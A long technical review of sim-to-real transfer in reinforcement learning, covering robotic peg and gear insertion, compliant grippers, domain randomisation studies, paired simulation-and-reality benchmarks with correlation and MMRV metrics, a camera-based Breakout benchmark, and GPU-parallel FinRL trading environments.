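The team tested the two halves of this rule separately and together, with 5,000 simulated trials for each version. Success rates were below 40% without the rule, with only the cut-off, or with only the discount, and rose to between 85% and 88% with both. The improvement held whether the team counted every success or only those with less than half a millimetre of overlap, so the rule made learning easier as well as more realistic. The tests were run in simulation, so they don't show how much the rule helped on the real arm.

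The other two techniques helped the policy find the hole at all:

- **A reward based on shape.** The reward measures how far points on the part's surface lie from the surface of the same part in its final position. It gave 88.6% simulated success, against 54.2% for the best alternative, which compared 13 marked points on each object.
- **A gradual change in starting height.** At first, the peg starts anywhere from 10 millimetres inside the hole to 10 millimetres above it. When the policy succeeds in more than 80% of episodes, the program raises the lower end of that range by 5 millimetres. This gave 88.6%, against 66.8% with no such schedule. The usual schedule, in which every peg starts at the same height and that height rises, reached only 32.4%, probably because the policy got used to pegs that were already partly in.

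The team randomised the positions of the parts and the arm and added noise to the observations, but did not vary friction or masses. They judged that they knew the robot's dynamics well enough, and that varying them lengthens training and may reduce precision.

### Making the real arm reach its target

The first policies stopped short of their targets on the real robot, partly because the simulator included the kind of artificial friction and damping that designers add to keep a simulation stable. Removing them helped, but friction in the real joints and imperfect compensation for gravity also contributed to the problem.

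At each step, the policy outputs a small movement $a_t$. The usual method adds it to the arm's current position $s_t$ to get the next target, while Tang and colleagues added it to the previous target $s^d_t$:

$$s^d_{t+1}=s_t+a_t\quad\text{(usual)}\qquad\qquad s^d_{t+1}=s^d_t+a_t\quad\text{(IndustReal)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller pulls the arm towards its target with 1 newton per millimetre of distance, that friction holds the arm until the pull exceeds 5 newtons, and that the policy commands 1 millimetre of movement per step. Under the usual rule, the target is always 1 millimetre ahead, so the pull stays at 1 newton and the arm never moves. Under the IndustReal rule, the target moves 1 millimetre further ahead at each step, so the pull reaches 6 newtons on the sixth step and the arm moves. At 60 steps per second, that takes a tenth of a second. A second version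 limits how far ahead the target can get, because the force would otherwise keep building when the arm is pressing against something solid.

The change takes one or two lines of code and needs no retraining. On the real arm, it reduced the average positioning error to about 2 millimetres, compared with 4.45 millimetres for the manufacturer's controller on the same task.

### Real success rates

In the insertion tests, the robot received a target position with a random error of up to 2 millimetres in each horizontal direction. In the full-sequence tests, it also had to find, pick up and carry the part.

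| Parts | Insertion in simulation | Insertion on the real arm | Full sequence on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 88.6% | 46 of 60 (77%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Gears | 82.0% | 37 of 40 (93%) | 39 of 40 (98%) |
| Mains plugs | – | 17 of 20 (85%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The peg policy inserted the mains plugs without having trained on them. Gear assembly did better on the real arm than in simulation, while peg insertion did worse. The comparison is only approximate because the simulated tests used smaller errors in the target position, up to 1 millimetre, and varied the starting positions differently.

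In most of the real-world failures, the part either slipped in the gripper or wedged against the side of the hole. Tang and colleagues expected a stronger gripper to stop the slipping, and hoped that simulated touch sensors and better friction models would help with both problems. They noted that they had not tried passive compliance (springy or soft parts in the robot itself).

GPU simulation made this work possible because PPO needs far more practice than a real-time simulator could supply. But the policy transferred to the real arm because of a rule for discounting unreliable simulation results, a more accurate friction model and a change to the controller, and the team could have used any of these with a slower simulator.

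### From 80% to 95%

*AutoMate* (2024) applied IndustReal's transfer methods to a much wider range of parts, again without demonstrations or training on the real robot. Its benchmark has 100 two-part assemblies.

In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) chose ten of these assemblies with simulated success above 99%. On a real Franka arm, the simulation-trained policies succeeded only up to about 80% of the time, while factories typically need 95% or more. The team attributes the drop to wrong masses and friction, errors in camera calibration and position estimates, and variation in how the part sits in the gripper.

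Their remedy keeps the simulated policy and trains a second one on the real robot to correct it. The two see different things:

| | Base policy | Correcting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in | Isaac Lab, under one day | The real world, half an hour |
| Input | Arm position and estimated socket position | Two camera images, force, arm position and speed, and the base policy's action |
| Reward | Detailed, at every step | 1 for a successful insertion, otherwise 0 |

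The correcting policy doesn't receive the estimated socket position, so errors in that estimate cannot distort its corrections. Its camera images also show details missing from the design files, such as which way up a USB plug goes. Training starts with 20 successful attempts by the base policy, and the program adds any new success that is faster than the median so far.

The combined policy succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, a relative improvement of 38.4% over the policy trained only in simulation, which implies that the simulation-only policy averaged roughly 70%. It also completed the task about 30% faster. A method that learned from the same 20 successes for half an hour, but without the simulation-trained policy, did badly. Simulation therefore produced a policy good enough to start practising with, and real-world practice closed most of the remaining gap.

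This study also shows how much slower contact-heavy simulation can be. The team took up to a day to train for 25 million steps in 128 parallel environments, or at least about 290 steps per second. The ANYmal run in Isaac Gym exceeded 120,000 steps per second. The computers and programs differ, but the gap is so large that the twenty-minute training loop used for walking robots isn't available for precise assembly.

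### A softer gripper, the same policy

In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) tested the passive compliance that IndustReal had left out. She uses "last centimeter gap" to mean the small errors in position or contact that remain after the usual remedies and make a grasp fail or the gripper hit something too hard.

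The policy learned to pick up objects in a simulator with only rigid bodies. Training already included domain randomisation, gradually harder tasks, and a final stage in which a camera-based policy learned to imitate another policy that had better information. The gripper changed from a rigid to a compliant one only when the policy moved to the real robot.

In one test, Hughes raised the table by 6 millimetres, so that the gripper met it sooner than the policy expected:

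| Table 6 millimetres too high | Rigid gripper | Compliant gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that lifted the object | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Attempts that ended in a safety stop | 53.3% | 16.7% |

A calculation with invented stiffness values shows why softness helps. If the arm's controller acts like a spring of 3,000 newtons per metre, a target 6 millimetres below the table surface presses a rigid gripper down with 18 newtons. Add a gripper that gives like a spring of 500 newtons per metre, and the two springs in series have a combined stiffness of

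$$k=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{3000}+\frac{1}{500}}\approx 430\ \text{newtons per metre}$$

The force falls to about 2.6 newtons, and the arm can carry on with the grasp instead of stopping.

The percentages fit 30 attempts per gripper, with lifts rising from 11 to 19 and safety stops falling from 16 to 5 with the compliant gripper. If so, the drop in safety stops is too large to blame on chance, but the rise in lifts is less certain. Hughes also singles out this raised-table test. Across her other tests, with changed surroundings and unfamiliar objects, she reports that compliance "generally" helped.

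Switching the real gripper from rigid to soft made the simulator less accurate, because the simulated gripper stayed rigid. The performance gap shrank even though the reality gap grew, with no new training, data or simulation.

*Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) reports something similar for Baloo, a large soft robot that lifts objects by wrapping its arms around them. It succeeded in 88% of real attempts, compared with 94.1% in simulation, without domain randomisation or any earlier check of the simulator against real data. The paper credits the robot's softness, which is plausible but untested because there was no rigid version for comparison.

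Software can imitate some of this softness. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in simulation on a generic square peg. One part of the policy plans the movement and contact force, and another adjusts the arm's stiffness during the task to keep the real force close to the plan. The policy handled several real insertions, some with negative clearance, without further training. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) goes further by no longer having the policy control contact forces. A simulation-trained policy plans at a high level, and a conventional controller uses a few measured masses and stiffnesses to work out the detailed movements. On the real robot, most objects reached their targets in every pushing trial, and a task that used a stair edge to flip an object succeeded in 88% of trials.

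### Which random variations help a real arm

Two studies from 2026 varied one part of the simulated scene at a time and measured success on real arms. The policies in both learned by imitating demonstrations generated in simulation, not by reinforcement learning. The results therefore concern what a policy should see in training, and the relative sizes of the effects may differ for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

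Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, used a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained it on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and ran it on a real two-arm robot with one camera. The five tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. The table gives average success over the five tasks.

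| What varied in training | Simulated tests in unfamiliar conditions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background textures | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position, by up to 1 centimetre | 33% | 21% |
| Table height, by up to 3 centimetres | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Each real-world success rate for a single task comes from at least 260 trials, far more than is usual in robotics. The two spatial variations helped most, although the real tests deliberately changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter but not the table height. This is probably because a policy trained at one table height can memorise how far to reach down, and then any small mismatch between the simulated and real set-ups ruins the grasp. When the height varies, the policy has to judge the distance from the image. Jin and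 colleagues give a similar explanation.

Changing the scene in every frame instead of once per episode helped further. Doing this for camera position raised the real-world success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the task. More realistic images also helped, but the gains were small beyond a medium setting.

Accurate physics mattered less than realistic images in these tests, even when the team distorted the simulator so that gravity was about a two-hundredth of its real value and there was almost no friction. That result makes sense for tasks such as pressing a bell, where success depends mostly on copying the right path, but it provides little evidence about inserting pegs.

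The team then trained a similar model with reinforcement learning in simulation. The average success rate on the real robot rose from 5.6% after copying demonstrations alone to 33.4%, and to 42.8% when the simulated training also included random variation.

In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a system that generates simulated demonstrations in which the robot grips the part of the object that the task requires, such as the body of a mug whose handle has to go on a hook. They tested which variations mattered on one task, moving a banana to a plate with a real Franka arm. Each number in the table is one policy's successes out of ten trials.

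| What varied in training | Diffusion Policy | ACT | VLA-adapter | Pi 0.5 | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, background | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Object position, lighting | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Object position, background | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Object position, lighting, random textures as background | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Object position, lighting, background | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

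"Background" here means images of the real workspace, which the team rebuilt from 10 to 20 photographs. Pi 0.5 and VLA-adapter are large pretrained models, and the other two policies are smaller. A fifth policy failed every time.

With ten trials per cell, a difference of 10 percentage points is one trial, so the table doesn't show whether lighting or background mattered more. The effect of object position is clearer, because all four policies succeeded less often when object position wasn't varied, and their total successes fell from 12 to 2. Here too, variation in position mattered more than variation in appearance.

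Varying the banana's position more widely in training helped only up to a point. The real banana always lay within a 10-centimetre window. Pi 0.5 succeeded 3 times in 10 when the training window was the same size, 5 times with a 20-centimetre window and 4 times with a 30-centimetre one. The wider windows also came with up to nine times as many demonstrations, so the gain may come partly from the extra data.

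In both studies, even the best policies failed in most attempts. Jin and colleagues' best policies had an average success rate of 43%. Li and colleagues' best averaged 25% over four tasks, from 40% for the banana to 10% for hanging a mug on a rack.

### Simulation-trained manipulation in late 2026

NVIDIA presents manipulation as the next skill that simulation will give robots. In the November 2026 announcement of Isaac Lab 3.0, Docca described a shift from walking to delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables, which Isaac Lab can now model through Newton. An earlier NVIDIA post, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Industrial Robotic Assembly Applications*, showed a gear-assembly policy moving from Isaac Lab to a UR10e industrial arm with no further training.

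According to the November announcement, GR00T 2, a large model that predicts how a scene will change and chooses the robot's actions, averaged 71% success over 50 tasks after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. But it learned from robot and human data that included 100,000 hours of first-person human recordings, so its success is weak evidence that skills learned in simulation now transfer. It may even be evidence that recordings of people make up for what simulators get wrong.

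Lee argues that most economically valuable robot tasks resemble hammering more than walking, and that nobody can yet simulate a rope or a half-full glass of wine well enough to train a robot on it, so companies must pay people to produce training data or let robots learn slowly on the job. He doubts that general-purpose robots will be ready for wide commercial use in the next few years. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, gives a more optimistic account, attributing the delay to poor touch sensors and motor models and calling the potential of simulation for dexterous work underrated.

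*DexFormer 2.0* (2026) reports a simulation-trained policy that picked up objects with two kinds of robot hand. In real trials, it succeeded 23 times out of 25 with a hand it had trained on and 17 times out of 25 with one it had not. Once the hand had closed in on the object, a scripted routine did the lifting and carrying.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* tested policies on three real assembly tasks after training them in simulation and converting them to use camera images. A policy trained to imitate 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time on each task.

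| Task | Camera policy in simulation | Same policy on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Peg | 55% | 85% |
| Leg | 44% | 56% |
| Drawer | 84% | 15% |

The simulation-trained policies did far better than the copied ones on every task. But the drawer task had the highest score in simulation and the lowest in reality, so a team that used simulated results to decide what to deploy would have chosen the task that worked least well.

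## Benchmarks that score the same policy in simulation and in reality

The drawer policy at the end of the previous section succeeded 84% of the time in simulation and 15% on the robot. A benchmark that runs only in a simulator can't show that the simulation-to-reality gap has narrowed, because its scores rise both when policies get better and when they fit the simulator's errors more closely.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that nearly all the models they tested scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, a popular simulated benchmark for robot arms. On a real arm, the same models ranged from poor to very good.

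A paired benchmark runs each policy on matching versions of a task, in simulation and on hardware, and applies the same test of success to both. The difference between a policy's two scores is its performance gap. Scores for several policies also show whether their ranking in simulation matches their ranking on hardware, which matters to a team that uses simulation to choose which policy to deploy.

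### Correlation, rank violations and replay error

Suppose that $N$ policies have real scores $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and simulated scores $y_1,\dots,y_N$. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i}(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means simulated scores help little in predicting real ones. The line can have any upward slope, so a simulator that halves every policy's score still has a correlation of 1.

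Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of Pearson's correlation coefficient. It drops when the relation between simulated and real success is curved, even if the simulation ranks the policies correctly. It is also unstable when all the policies are about equally good in reality, because small chance differences then determine its value. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the two orderings, so a curved relation doesn't lower it if the order is right. But it treats a swap between policies with 50% and 52% real success like a swap between policies with 10% and 90%.

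They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the simulator and reality disagree about whether policy $i$ is worse than policy $j$, and 0 otherwise. MMRV is the largest real difference in success rate among each policy's disagreements, averaged over all policies, so lower is better. With two policies, a simulator that ranks them in the wrong order gets an MMRV of 0.02 if their real success rates are 50% and 52%, and 0.80 if they are 10% and 90%.

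The replay error does not score a policy at all. It is the rough estimate of the dynamics gap from the first section, in which engineers replay recorded real actions in the simulator:

$$\mathcal E_{\text{replay}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend it when testing new policies on hardware is too expensive or dangerous. It covers only the movements in the recording, and it ignores camera images, because the replayed actions don't depend on what the simulated camera sees.

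A lower replay error can make simulated rankings more reliable. Li, Hsu and colleagues tuned the stiffness and damping of a simulated arm to reduce a similar error, the sum of the average errors in the gripper's position and rotation. A replayed grasp missed a drinks can before tuning and picked it up afterwards. They then repeated their benchmark on this task with two worse settings. As the error rose from 0.131 to 0.267 and then 0.432, the MMRV rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and then 0.100. This is one task with three settings, so it shows only the direction of the effect.

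### Stack Dishware, worked through

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a single video of a tabletop into a simulated scene. One model picks out the objects, another generates their 3D shapes, and a vision-language model then estimates each object's mass and friction. The scene can run in simulators such as Isaac Lab.

The team tested five large pretrained robot models on seven tasks, with 25 attempts per model and task. In the "Stack Dishware" task, the robot puts a bowl on a plate and then a cup in the bowl. Three models attempted it after the team trained each one further on 50 real demonstrations. The last column comes from a rerun in PolaRiS.

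| Stack Dishware | Real robot | SimFoundry | PolaRiS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi 0 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| Pi 0.5 | 100% | 64% | 8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation with reality | – | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | – | 0 | 0.20 |

The real average is 80% and the SimFoundry average is 32.7%, so the correlation is

$$r=\frac{(20)(1.3)+(20)(31.3)+(-40)(-32.7)}{\sqrt{20^2+20^2+40^2}\;\sqrt{1.3^2+31.3^2+32.7^2}}\approx\frac{1960}{2218}\approx 0.88$$

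The one disagreement is between Pi 0 and Pi 0.5, which tied in reality but not in simulation. It adds nothing to the MMRV because their real difference is zero. PolaRiS gave Pi 0 and GR00T N1.6 the same score, although they were 60 points apart on the robot. A tie in simulation counts for only one of the two models, so the MMRV is 60 points divided by three models, or 0.20.

SimFoundry ranks the three models correctly, but its scores are far too low, by 66, 36 and 40 points. A team could safely use the ranking to pick Pi 0.5, but the scores would lead it to reject Pi 0 as unreliable, even though Pi 0 never failed on the real robot.

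The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is calculated from only three models. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three models would still produce a correlation of 0.88 or more about one time in six.

### Where the simulated scores fall short

Across all seven tasks, Ranawaka and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018. Simulated success rates fell further short of real ones on some tasks than on others. On the four tasks that the models attempted without further training, they succeeded on average in 49% of real attempts and 47% of simulated ones. On the three tasks with further training, including Stack Dishware, they succeeded on average in 50% of real attempts and 14% of simulated ones.

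Those three tasks have several steps, and a failure at any step fails the whole attempt, so small extra errors in simulation add up. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models did somewhat better in simulation than in reality at clearing five objects off a table. Training on real images may also have made the models more sensitive to the slight differences in simulated ones.

The team raised the correlation by starting the simulated attempts with the first steps already done. On Stack Dishware, the simulated scores became 64%, 80% and 24%, and the correlation rose to 0.96. But these scores are for part of the task, while the real scores are for all of it, so the performance gap shrank partly because the simulated task was easier. On a task that involved putting a marker in a drawer, all three models now scored higher in simulation than on the robot.

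The correlation also depends on how researchers combine tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots learn from human demonstrations, computes one correlation over 16 pairs of method and task. Doing the same with SimFoundry's 29 pairs gives about 0.81, lower than the average of the separate task correlations, because the simulator understates performance on some tasks much more than on others.

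### Agreement that did not hold for other models

The best-known earlier paired benchmark is SIMPLER, which Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced in the paper that proposed the MMRV. All three benchmarks had correlations of about 0.9 in the papers that introduced them, but the agreement was much worse when other teams reran two of them with different models.

| Benchmark | How it builds the scene | Correlation in its own paper | Correlation in a later rerun |
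|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER (2024) | Simulated objects in front of a real photograph | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| PolaRiS (2025) | Three-dimensional reconstruction from video | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| SimFoundry (2026) | Objects generated automatically from one video | 0.91 | – |

SIMPLER's figure comes from three tasks on a Google robot, with six versions of robot models. One had barely begun training and another had finished. This wide range of ability makes policies easier to rank and tends to raise the correlation. The rerun, in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), used five newer models that were probably closer in ability. It also varied the lighting, the layout and the wording of instructions, with only five real-world attempts for each combination of model, task and type of change.

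*AutoEval* (2025) reports a similar failure for a single model. Open-π0 did very badly in SIMPLER at putting a toy aubergine in a sink, but often succeeded on the real robot. The paper instead proposes letting real robots run and score their own tests. The results had a correlation of 0.942 with those of tests run by people, and the method cut the evaluators' working time by more than 99%.

PolaRiS was partly a response to SIMPLER's limits. Most recent models use a camera that moves with the robot's wrist, and a flat photograph can't serve as the background for a moving camera. Jain and colleagues instead film a real scene for two to five minutes and reconstruct it in three dimensions, so the simulator can render it from any angle.

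Realistic scenes were still not enough to rank the models. In a test that combined real motion with simulated images, most of the error came from the images. The team therefore trained every model for 1,000 more steps on data that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from scenes and tasks outside the benchmark. This took less than 25 minutes and adapted the models to simulated images. The correlation between simulated and real scores then averaged 0.9 across six scenes and was never below 0.81. Training for much longer lowered the correlation again.

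Ranawaka and colleagues skipped the extra training when they reran PolaRiS, because they wanted to test models exactly as they were. Their average correlation of 0.31 leaves out one task where the correlation was undefined because every model scored zero in simulation. A version of Pi 0.5 with the extra training did better in PolaRiS, but they left it out of the comparison. Their result shows that PolaRiS depends on the extra training, but not which benchmark predicts better when each is used as its developers intended.

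*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* supports a little extra training. In REALM, a benchmark built on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, brief training on simulated data raised the average correlation between simulated and real results from 0.79 to 0.88. The correlation therefore depends on the models and tasks as well as the simulator, so a team with a new model has to check it again.

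### Models that learned from demonstrations

The models in these benchmarks learned mainly from recordings of people operating real robots, then ran in a simulator in which they had trained only briefly or not at all. They therefore had little chance to learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. The order was reversed for ANYmal and the robot hands, which trained in simulation before running in reality.

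A reinforcement learning policy may spend billions of steps in the same simulator that later scores it, giving it far more exposure to that simulator than a model trained on demonstrations has. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite earlier navigation work by Kadian and colleagues, in which policies trained in simulation may have exploited the simulator's imperfections. A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results for models trained on demonstrations is therefore weak evidence about policies trained in the simulator.

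### A video game played through a camera

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) presents a paired benchmark that does use reinforcement learning. It is meant for the "autonomous Internet of Things" (AIoT), networks of sensors and devices that software controls without a person. Because experiments on power grids or buildings are expensive and risky, the benchmark uses the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The equipment cost less than 400 US dollars, excluding computers.

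They trained three agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard off-policy method, each in a different system:

- **Simulation.** The agent receives the game's own images, and the game waits for each action.
- **Real visual input.** A camera films the game on a monitor. The game still waits for each action.
- **Full physical system.** The game runs on a second computer at 60 frames per second and doesn't wait. The agent watches through a camera and sends its actions through an electronic keyboard, which holds each key for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists.

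The benchmark expresses scores relative to people:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{random player's score}}{\text{average human's score}-\text{random player's score}}$$

A score of 0 is no better than random play, and 1 is as good as an average person. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and then played 100 test games per system. The scores are averages of the middle half of those games.

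| System | Time to train there | Score of the agent trained there | Score of the simulation-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Real visual input | 8.2 days | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Full physical system | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The simulation-trained agent's score fell from more than eleven times human level in simulation to almost the level of random play in reality. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues report this as a 1160% decline, which is the difference between the two normalised scores as a percentage of human level. Relative to the simulated score, the drop was 99.8%.

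In the middle system, the game still waited for the agent, so there was no delay and the images alone were enough to cause the failure. The camera images were slightly blurred, distorted and darker, with shifted colours, but a person could play from them without difficulty. Because the simulation-trained agent had already failed at this stage, its results can't show how much damage the delay alone would have done.

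Delay and real-time play also seem to matter, as the score of agents trained in the physical systems fell from 0.65 to 0.49 when the game no longer waited for the agent. But the team trained only one agent per system, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

Training on real images didn't make the agents robust either. When the team shifted the cropped camera image up by five pixels, the agents' scores fell from 0.65 and 0.49 to 0.02. The camera had stayed in one place throughout training, so the agents had never trained on shifted images.

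The team did not randomise the simulated images, so this benchmark measures the gap for an agent with no protection against it. Randomising them might recover much of the lost Breakout score, as it recovered much of the accuracy that OpenAI's vision network lost on the real Rubik's Cube.

Simulation is still attractive because training is much faster. The simulated agent took about 390 steps per second, and the agent in the full system took about 6. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues suggest running several physical systems in parallel, as Isaac Gym does with simulated ones, but each copy would need its own camera, keyboard device and pair of computers.

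### What these benchmarks show about GPU simulators

PolaRiS runs in Isaac Sim, and Ranawaka and colleagues export their scenes to simulators such as Isaac Lab. Both can therefore use GPU simulation, but only to test existing models. Faster simulation allows more attempts, which makes the test more precise. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 25 attempts and 1 point with 2,500. But more attempts would not move Pi 0's simulated score on Stack Dishware from 34% towards its real score of 100%. The number of real attempts still limits the comparison, because a robot has to carry out each one.

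A GPU simulator can still be a poor predictor of real performance. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested Isaac Lab as a baseline and found that its results had a correlation with real ones of only 0.24 for threading a rope and 0.65 for pushing a T-shaped block. The paper's own simulator reached 0.83 and 0.91, even without its physics adjustments. In a third task, packing a toy, one policy's success rate peaked after 5,000 training iterations and fell sharply by 7,000, both in this simulator and on the robot. A paired benchmark that tracks reality this well can help a team decide when to stop training.

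None of these benchmarks varies simulation throughput while holding everything else fixed. They change the simulator, the scene or the model, and in the Breakout benchmark the slower systems also have different images and timing. The closest experiment is As and colleagues' comparison of 128 and 8,192 simulated copies. The effect of the extra copies appeared only on the real robot, so a benchmark run only in simulation would not have shown it.

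That experiment is too small for the measures in this section, because the correlation between simulated and real scores for only two policies is always 1 or −1 if their scores differ. A fuller test would train several policies at each of several numbers of copies, with the same physics and total number of steps, and then score them all in simulation and in reality.

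## Stock and cryptocurrency trading in 2,048 parallel markets

FinRL is an open-source project, led from Columbia University, that uses reinforcement learning to train trading programs. Its library FinRL-Meta brought Isaac Gym's parallel-environment approach to finance. Since 2023 the project has also run contests in which teams train agents in GPU environments supplied by the organisers. The first three drew 200 people from 22 countries, according to *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025). The parallel environments replay recorded prices, so running more of them adds no new market history.

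### What a FinRL environment contains

The standard stock task trades the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index once a day. Besides the cash, holdings and prices mentioned in the first section, the state holds some indicators calculated from past prices, such as a moving average. With $K$ stocks and $I$ indicators per stock, that makes $K(I+2)+1$ numbers, or 181 for 30 stocks and four indicators. The action is the number of shares of each stock to buy or sell. The agent can't sell more than it holds, so it can't bet on a fall. The reward is the change in the portfolio's value:

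$$r_{t+1}=v_{t+1}-v_t,\qquad v_t=b_t+\mathbf p_t^{\top}\mathbf h_t$$

where $b_t$ is the cash, $\mathbf p_t$ the prices and $\mathbf h_t$ the holdings. The environment charges 0.1% of the value of every purchase or sale, to cover commission and slippage (the difference between the price a trader expects and the price paid).

*Environment*, a page in the FinRL Contest organisers' documentation, gives an example of one step. An agent has $100,000 in cash and ten shares priced at $200. It buys five more, and the price rises to $201. Cash falls by $1,000 while the holding grows from $2,000 to $3,015, so the reward is $15. The example leaves out the 0.1% transaction cost, which would be $1, or a fifth of the $5 gain on the new shares.

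The environment produces the next state by looking up the next recorded prices, which the agent's orders do not affect. Wang and colleagues note that transitions may therefore be deterministic in training but are random in real-time trading.

### How FinRL's developers define the gap

Liu and colleagues, who built FinRL-Meta, use "simulation-to-reality gap" to mean that environments made from historical data may not simulate markets accurately, so a trained agent can't be deployed directly in a real market. They blame noisy data, survivorship bias and overfitting, all described in the first section. In a longer account of the library, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) also blame delays in data, orders and rewards, and the fact that prices reveal only part of the market's underlying condition.

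Better simulators could remove delay and survivorship bias, which are faults in the simulator. Noise and overfitting would remain even with a perfect record of the market, because there is only one market history.

Survivorship bias can also remain when researchers choose stocks by their index membership at the start of the test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FinRL-Podracer*, trained agents on the companies in the NASDAQ-100 index on 13 May 2019, the first day of their test. This choice of companies keeps later knowledge out of the test, but the training prices began years earlier and came only from companies that had done well enough to be in the index by 2019. An agent can learn from such data that buying after a fall is usually profitable, because companies that never recovered are missing.

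### Paper trading as the test on the real system

FinRL's equivalent of running a policy on a robot is paper trading, in which the agent places pretend orders at live market prices. Liu and colleagues consider backtests unpersuasive because of information leakage and overfitting, so their pipeline ends with a day of paper trading:

1. Train the agent on several days of recent prices.
2. Test it on the days that follow, and adjust the training settings.
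3. Retrain it with those settings on all of these days together.
4. Paper trade for one day, then move the whole window forward by a day and repeat.

Liu and colleagues point out that paper trading makes trading one of the few reinforcement learning tasks that researchers can check against the real world without a major investment. These checks are slow because a team can paper trade a given day only once, though it can rerun a backtest as often as it likes. A robot hand, by comparison, can attempt a task dozens of times in an afternoon.

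The usual measure of a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is good. When the true ratio is small, an estimate from $T$ years of daily returns has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt T$, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years of trading before its result is two standard errors above zero.

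Liu and colleagues demonstrated the pipeline by paper trading the 30 Dow stocks from 1 to 12 September 2022, comparing a PPO agent with a random forest, a conventional machine learning method. Those dates contain seven trading days, so the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio would be about 6. The experiment shows that the software works, but it was too short to establish whether the agent has any skill.

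### How fast the parallel markets run

Holzer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ensemble Methods for Stock Trading and Crypto Trading Tasks*, and Wang and colleagues both measured sampling speed on one A100, the data-centre GPU on which NVIDIA had timed Isaac Gym:

| Task | One environment, samples per second | 2,048 environments, samples per second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 stocks, daily prices (Holzer and colleagues) | 185 | 8,814 | 48 times |
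| Bitcoin, order-book data for every second (Holzer and colleagues) | 66 | 114,886 | 1,746 times |
| 30 stocks, daily prices (Wang and colleagues) | about 138 | 227,213 | 1,650 times |

The two measurements of the stock task differ by a factor of 26 with the same GPU and number of environments, so the result depends heavily on the environment's code. The speed-ups also overstate the benefit of running environments in parallel, because a single environment leaves nearly all of the GPU idle. A fairer comparison would use a well-written program on a CPU.

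### Why the organisers want speed

Holzer and colleagues give two main reasons for running thousands of markets. One is that it makes training more stable. Policy gradient methods such as PPO estimate which way to change the policy by averaging over many simulated episodes, or trajectories:

$$\nabla J(\theta)\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,g_i$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$, $R_i$ is the return of trajectory $i$, and $g_i$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to make that trajectory's actions more likely. The average becomes less noisy as $N$ grows, which is useful in finance because rewards are very noisy.

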